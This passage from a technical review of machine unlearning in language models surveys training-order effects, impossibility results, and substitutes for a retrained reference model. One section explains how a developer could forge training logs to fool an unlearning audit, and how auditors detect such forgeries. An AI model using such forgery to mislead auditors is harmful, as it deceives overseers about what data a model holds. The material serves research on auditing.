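Yu and colleagues tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 billion to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model in four stages: following instructions, TOFU's invented authors, GSM8K mathematics problems, and refusals of unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model, with the refusals first, second, third or last and the other stages in the same order, and then unlearned the refusals. Retraining without the refusals would leave the same three stages in the same order, so all four versions of a model have the same reference apart from random variation.

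The versions behaved very differently after the same unlearning procedure. With gradient ascent, the change in GSM8K accuracy varied by 24 percentage points across the four orders for Llama 2 13B and by 28 points for Qwen 2.5 14B. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the refusals came last. For Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the refusals came first, but by only 2.9 when they came last. In some cases, two versions that gave nearly identical predictions before unlearning diverged during it, so testing their behavior beforehand would not have revealed the difference.

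Training order also affected how far forgetting spread. In a separate test, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on two wordings of the same unsafe answers, then unlearned one of them. The other wording also became unlikely in two of the six training orders.

The experiments compare the unlearned models with one another and not with a retrained model, so they don't show how far each one was from the reference. The main table gives one figure per combination, so variation between seeds may explain part of the spread. But with a 28-point difference, the four models probably don't all match a single target.

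Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method cannot use only forget-set gradients, ignore the training history, and match retraining all at once; it can do at most two of the three. Their result does not rule out methods that use retained data, methods that prepare for deletion during training (such as sharding or the sinks in NULLs), or methods with formal guarantees based on more information. It also allows methods that use the training history. *Revisiting the Past*, for example, starts from a copy of the model saved before it trained on the forget set, and uses that copy to estimate how the forget set changes the weights. A method that uses only forget-set gradients and ignores the history could still come close to the reference for a particular model, but its success would depend on that model's history as well as on the method.

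*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) gives an even simpler case, in which the order of training plays no part. A learner that keeps only the smallest number in its data learns 3 from both {3, 5, 9} and {3, 8, 9}. Retraining without 3 would give 5 in the first case and 8 in the second. An unlearning method that receives only the model and the request to forget 3 has the same information both times, so it can't give the right answer to both. Training discarded the numbers it would need. Language models store far more about their data than this learner does, so it is unclear how often they face the same problem.

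### The same weights from different data

In that example, a model that contains only the number 3 could have come from either dataset. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that something similar can happen with neural networks. Training usually averages the updates from a small batch of examples. Two examples that would move a weight by 2 and 6 have the same effect on it as two that would move it by 3 and 5, because both pairs average 4. So a training run that used an unwanted example may reach almost the same weights as some run that never used it.

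A dishonest developer could claim that a model was never trained on an example without changing the model. Suppose the developer keeps a log of the weights and the batch at every step, and an auditor checks it by repeating steps. In the log, the developer replaces every batch that contains the unwanted example with another batch that gives nearly the same update. The log then describes a training run without the example, and each step passes the audit if the two updates are close enough. Thudi and colleagues found such replacements for standard models and datasets.

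Later work suggests that this deception is harder than it first appeared. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that existing forgeries often leave errors several orders of magnitude larger than those from honestly repeating a training step, so a careful auditor could detect them. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, data points that closely mimic another point's update are extremely rare.

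These findings make fraud easier to catch when there is a log to check. Someone who has only the finished model still can't establish that it is never-trained, however well it scores on forget quality or any other test. Thudi and colleagues therefore focus on the procedure, as Bourtoule and colleagues do, and conclude that a developer can support only the claim that it ran a suitable algorithm under outside scrutiny.

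They go further and argue that this invalidates approximate unlearning, because an untouched model already counts as one that retraining could have produced. The argument holds if the definition requires only that retraining could reach the same weights. It is less convincing if the definition compares probabilities. Ordinary training without an author's profile could in principle produce a model that recites the profile, but it almost never would. To make that outcome common, a developer would have to choose batches for that purpose, which is a different training procedure.

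### Matching outputs without losing the ability

A match in behavior may also not last. Lee, Foote and colleagues tested an idealized form of unlearning in which the developer already has a never-trained model and trains the original model to copy its outputs. Their Korean experiment used models with 100 million weights. They trained the original on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and the never-trained model on the English alone. They then trained the original to reproduce the never-trained model's word probabilities on both languages until the difference was close to zero. As a control, they trained another model from random weights to match the never-trained model in the same way.

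They then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates. The copyist that started as the original model learned Korean much faster than the never-trained model, while the one that started from random weights learned it at about the same speed as the never-trained model. The results for multiplication and division followed the same pattern.

Before this extra training, both copyists produced nearly the same outputs as the never-trained model, so the difference must lie mainly in their weights, in ways those outputs did not reveal. The original model had apparently learned to suppress its Korean without losing it. A tiny remaining difference in the outputs could in principle have contained some information about Korean, but the second copyist trained on the same kind of target and gained no comparable advantage.

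Comparing outputs, even on every forget-set question and with a perfect reference, can therefore miss an ability that a few steps of training would restore. Lee, Foote and colleagues treat resistance to relearning as part of the goal because they are concerned with dangerous abilities. For other kinds of content, how much this resistance matters depends on who can train the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them, but someone who can only send questions to a chatbot sees only the outputs, which are the same for both models.

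## Substitutes when retraining is impossible

Nobody retrains a large deployed model without the forget set to get a reference for unlearning. Meta used more than 184,000 GPU-hours to pretrain Llama-2-7B, which is small by today's standards, and would need about as many again for each forget set. Researchers have instead tried to estimate how the never-trained model would answer. The best-tested substitute is to switch off source-specific neurons, as Ghosal and colleagues do in NULLs, but developers have to build those neurons in before training. The other substitutes work on existing models, and each relies on a different assumption about the never-trained model.

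### Who's Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make the chat version of Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter novels. For every token in the novels, they combined two methods to estimate what a model that had never trained on the books would predict next. They call this the generic prediction.

The first way starts by training a copy of the model further on the books and on synthetic discussions of them. This reinforced model brings up Harry Potter at the slightest excuse, and completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione. Any token it favors more than the original model does is probably connected to the books. Language models give each possible next token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. If $v_{\text{orig}}$ and $v_{\text{reinf}}$ are the two models' scores, the generic score is

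$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{orig}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinf}} - v_{\text{orig}}),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $\alpha$ is 5.

Suppose the original model scores "magic" at 5.0 and "law" at 3.0 as continuations of "Harry Potter studies", and further training on the books moves these scores to 5.6 and 2.8. The generic score for "magic" is $5.0 - 5 \times 0.6 = 2.0$. The score for "law" stays at 3.0, which is now the higher of the two. Without the ReLU, "law" would rise to 4.0 only because training on the books lowered its score.

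The formula can fail when two answers from the books are both plausible. Eldan and Russinovich give the example of Harry setting off to find a friend. If further training raises the score for "Hermione" but not "Ron", the formula lowers only the score for "Hermione", and "Ron" becomes the top answer.

The second way deals with this by replacing distinctive names. GPT-4 produced a dictionary of about 1,500 terms with generic equivalents, such as "Jon" for Harry, "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. The original model reads the passage with these replacements, and its scores take the place of $v_{\text{orig}}$ in the formula. The table shows the effect with made-up scores.

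| Next token | Original model | Reinforced model | Formula alone | Original model, names replaced | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 9.0 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 1.0 | −38.0 |
| Hermione | 8.5 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | −41.5 |
| the | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Eldan and Russinovich then fine-tuned the original model to predict the highest-scoring token after the original text. This took about one GPU-hour. The probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to zero, while the probability of "the" rose from 9% to 57%. When asked who Harry Potter is, the fine-tuned model described him as a British actor, writer and director.

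That answer is a poor imitation of a model retrained without the books, which would still learn from other texts that Harry Potter is a fictional wizard. Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge that their method may erase this knowledge too, and suggest restoring it with further training. They also found a few leaks, such as the model still listing Hogwarts among famous fictional schools. But they point out that none of the leaks required training on the books, so a never-trained model would probably give the same answers.

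Later tests found more knowledge left behind, along with answers that fit neither a model trained on the books nor one that never saw them. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) reports that the unlearned model denied that there was a book series called "Harry Potter", but described *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* as a mystery novel by Chris Moriarty. A model with no training data about the series might well invent an author, but it would have no reason to deny that the series exists. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that a model that had supposedly unlearned Harry Potter identified him and named J. K. Rowling when asked in Russian. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, cite work that recovered information after this method just by changing the question format. Yoon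 and colleagues class the method as knowledge editing, because it overwrites answers without removing the influence of the books.

### Averaging over other names

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, gave name replacement a theoretical basis and applied it to real people. They treat the facts about a person, $E$, as a hidden common cause of the text a model reads, $X$, and the token that follows, $Y$. A biography of a historian mentions archives and then Berlin because both fit his life. To remove this link, they average over all the lives the person might have had:

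$$P(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_e P(Y \mid X=x, E=e)\,P(E=e).$$

The $do$ means that someone fixes the text by hand, so it carries no information about which life is the real one. The model knows only the real life, so Liu and colleagues borrow other people's:

1. Replace the person's name in the text with another name, and instruct the model to complete a passage about the new person.
2. Record the probabilities for the next token.
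3. Wherever the new name appears among the predictions, change it back.

They repeat this for 20 names, average the probabilities, and train the model to reproduce the average when it reads the real name. The third step stops the model from answering about the replacement person instead. In a test without that step, they replaced the actress Dany Robin with Donald Trump, and the trained model gave Trump's birth name when asked for Robin's.

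Averaging the model's predictions across names can produce an admission of ignorance that no single name would. Suppose that for each of the 20 names, the model gives 60% probability to a different birthplace and 10% to "I", the start of an apology. In the average, each birthplace has 3% and "I" still has 10%. Always picking the most likely token would therefore produce a birthplace for each name alone, but an apology from the average.

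The average also loses most of what the name suggests about the person. In the formula, $P(E=e)$ is the same whatever the person is called, whereas a never-trained model would give more weight to lives that suit the name. Liu and colleagues used one list for everyone, with names such as Najaf Mansoor, Elsa Nordström and Giovanni Carbone. Suppose two of the 20 names are Italian, and the model gives Italy an 80% probability as the birthplace for those two and 2% for the rest. The average for Italy is just under 10%, even if the person to be forgotten has an unmistakably Italian name. A list of 20 Italian names would preserve the link to Italy. Liu and colleagues did something similar with book titles, replacing "Shale Stories" with "Slate Tales" so that the model could still infer the subject.

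Liu and colleagues could check the method against a never-trained model only on TOFU's invented authors. With 20 authors to forget, using a single replacement name came closer to the never-trained model than averaging over 20 names did. Averaging pushed the truth ratios toward 1, while the never-trained model's ratios were often far from 1. They therefore present the number of names as a choice between imitating retraining and avoiding invented answers.

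They had no such model for real people. They chose 100 people whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 2,000 views a month, and excluded celebrities because too many other documents mention them. In one comparison, the model trained on 20 replacement names declined 84% of questions about the forgotten people, the one trained on a single name declined 82%, and their version of the Who's Harry Potter method declined 49%. (They give the first figure as over 90% in the text, perhaps because the charts scale each score to the best method's.) The small gap between the first two suggests that averaging wasn't the main source of refusals here. The chat model probably already declined many questions about the unfamiliar replacement names.

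### Predicting the outputs from data attribution

Unlike name replacement, data attribution takes into account which documents are in the forget set, because it estimates how much each training example contributes to each output. In *Attribute-to-Delete*, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) use data attribution to predict what a retrained model would output, then train the original model to match the prediction.

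They first train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a linear formula to the results. The formula gives every training example $i$ a weight $\beta_i(x)$, its effect on the output for an input $x$. If $f_x(\theta)$ is the original model's output and $F$ is the forget set, the predicted output of the retrained model is

$$h(x) = f_x(\theta) - \sum_{i \in F} \beta_i(x).$$

Suppose an image classifier favors the label "cat" for a certain photo by a margin of 4.0. The forget set contains that photo, with a weight of 1.5, and two similar ones with weights of 0.5 and 0.2. Subtracting these weights gives a predicted margin of 1.8 after retraining, so the classifier should still call the photo a cat, but less confidently. The same calculation gives every other example its own target margin. Gradient ascent doesn't use such targets, so it can overshoot the right margin for one example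 before reaching the right margin for another.

When Georgiev and colleagues used only each example's effect on itself and ignored the effects of similar images, their predictions were still good for randomly chosen forget sets but worse for sets of related images. Real requests, such as removing everything about one person, involve related examples.

The KLoM score measures how closely unlearned models match retrained ones. For each input, it compares the margins from 100 unlearned models with those from 100 retrained models, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A score of zero is a perfect match, and a model reduced to random guessing scores badly. The evaluation reports the 95th percentile across inputs as well as the average, because an average alone can hide a few bad failures.

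On two image tasks, the method came close to full retraining and beat earlier gradient-based methods. The fine-tuning step takes little computation, but the comparison leaves out the work of estimating the weights, which took between 1,000 and 40,000 training runs in one experiment. An estimator called TRAK needed a thousandth of the computation and gave worse results, though still better than the earlier methods.

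Georgiev and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and nobody seems to have adapted their method to language models since. A classifier with ten labels has only ten scores to predict for each image, while a language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens at every position in an answer. Lu and colleagues judged that most attribution methods require too much computation for unlearning language models. They instead trained a small classifier to predict which author's data an answer came from, which helps steer a model away from the forget set but doesn't predict what the never-trained model would write.

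The prediction step has improved for language models. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) work backward through every step of a training run to calculate how a small change in each example's weight would alter a given output. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on instructions, removed a random 1% of the examples, retrained, and compared the retrained model's loss on exam questions with their predictions. The average correlation over many such removals was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. The predictions were less accurate when they removed larger shares of the data, up to 20%.

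This is the closest check so far of predicted outputs against retrained language models, but it is still far from predicting an answer about a forgotten person. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random fine-tuning examples rather than every document about one subject, and they predicted the loss on a given text rather than the text a model would write. They also fixed the random seed, so the prediction is for one retrained model. Averaging over seeds would predict the typical retrained model but take more compute.

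For a single request, the method also takes more compute than retraining. Predicting each output takes three to five times as much compute as the training run, so 400 questions would take as much as 1,200 to 2,000 training runs. The pass for each output covers every possible forget set, so the method takes less compute than retraining only when there are many different requests. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute by measuring combinations of outputs and estimating the individual outputs from them. Their largest language model has 92 million weights and was trained on simple stories.

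Even a model trained to match perfect predictions might keep the knowledge in its weights, as Lee, Foote and colleagues found with Korean.

### Models that already lack the data

A model whose training data ends before a person became known, or before a book came out, is already a never-trained model for that subject. The song experiments used the two models that predate The Weeknd's "Drive" in this way. Using a cutoff date is easier than searching for every relevant document, but it works only for recent subjects. It also isn't perfectly reliable, since the model trained on text from before 1931 gave information about the Second World War.

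An older model differs from the deployed one in many other ways too. It is usually smaller, it may decline questions differently because of its post-training, and it lacks data on everything else that happened after its cutoff. The same problem arises with a contemporary model that was not trained on the data. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) uses ICLM-7B, which was not trained on the novels, as the reference for unlearned versions of four other models, including Llama 3.1 8B. If an unlearned Llama and ICLM answer differently, the cause could be the unlearning or other differences between the two models.

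A control group of questions about invented singers would help show whether a gap between the models is specific to a real singer or reflects how often they decline questions in general. Suppose the older model declines 20% of questions about a singer who became famous after its training cutoff, and the unlearned model declines 60%. If they also decline 20% and 60% of questions about invented singers, the gap comes from their general tendency to decline. If both decline 20% of questions about invented singers, the unlearned model is responding differently to questions about the real singer.

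### Small retrained models

Developers who can't retrain a large model can train a small one with and without the forget set, and assume that the large model would change in a similar way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this kind of assumption in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained models with 40 million to 760 million weights on ten different training sets, then compared the models' losses on six test sets. Ranking the training sets by loss mostly gave a similar order for the largest model and for models with 57 million weights, which took 175 times less computation to train. On some tests this held even when the small models' answers were no better than random guesses.

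The correlations were weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, the only two tests on which they broke down with the smallest models. This is discouraging for unlearning, because both tests involve question answering and TriviaQA depends on factual knowledge. On individual questions, the small models predicted the large ones well for most of a sentence-completion test, but less well for SQuAD.

Khaddaj and colleagues also changed the whole training set each time, for example from Wikipedia to another source. Removing one person's documents is a far smaller change, and a small model may never have learned the facts in them. In that case, removing the documents would change a lot in the large model but nothing in the small one. Small models may be a better guide to verbatim text. In the experiment that deleted memorized passages, retrained models of very different sizes still completed similar shares of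 them. But each model had its own list of passages, and the larger models had probably memorized more before the deletion.

### Invented people and unguessable facts

Developers can also fine-tune the deployed model on invented people, as in TOFU. The resulting reference can show how the model answers questions about people it was never trained on, but not what a retrained model would have learned about a real person from other documents.

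Deeb and Roger need no reference model because they choose facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as random birth years for random names. They make a model unlearn all the facts, retrain it on four-fifths of them, and test it on the rest. A never-trained model would learn nothing useful about the remaining fifth, so its score is known in advance to be about chance. The unlearned models did far better. When unlearning had done little damage to other abilities, accuracy recovered to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, for every method they tested.

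Deeb and Roger had to add the birth years by fine-tuning, and they warn that such facts may respond differently to unlearning. They also used real facts from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, which avoids that problem. The test detects knowledge that unlearning has hidden but not removed. It doesn't show how a never-trained model would answer, and it works only for facts that nobody could guess.

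### One question about Benedetto Varchi

Liu and colleagues print several models' answers to a question about the professions of Benedetto Varchi, a sixteenth-century Florentine humanist, historian and poet. The first three rows of the table are published answers from Llama-2-7B-chat after unlearning, and the other rows give the answers the remaining substitutes would probably produce.

| Substitute | Answer about Varchi |
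|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter method | Invents: a Swiss-Italian mathematician, physicist and engineer (1684–1743) |
| One replacement name | Invents: a Swiss-Italian physician, naturalist and philosopher |
| Average of 20 names | Abstains, and suggests that the name may be misspelled |
| Data attribution | Writes no answer, but could estimate how likely "historian" would be |
| Model with an earlier cutoff | Answers correctly if it learned about him, since he predates any modern cutoff |
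| Small retrained model | Guesses, perhaps an Italian writer or painter |
| Invented Italians | Guesses or abstains, depending on post-training |

The first row comes from Liu and colleagues' version of the method, which replaces names but leaves out the reinforced model. Both invented answers keep an Italian connection, so some of the name's influence remained after training.

Nobody has retrained Llama 2 without Varchi, so we can't tell which row is closest. If the forget set is only his Wikipedia page, the text Liu and colleagues used for unlearning, a retrained model could have learned that he was a historian from other pages about Florence. All three published answers would then be wrong. If the forget set is every document that mentions him, the retrained model might abstain, as the average of 20 names does, or it might guess that he was an Italian scholar and be partly right.

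A smaller experiment could at least rank the substitutes. Researchers could take a model of about a billion weights with a public training corpus, retrain it without the pages on a few dozen people like Varchi, and give it the same post-training as the original. They could then ask the retrained model and each substitute the same questions, and count how often each substitute responds as the retrained model does, whether by guessing, inventing, abstaining or answering correctly.
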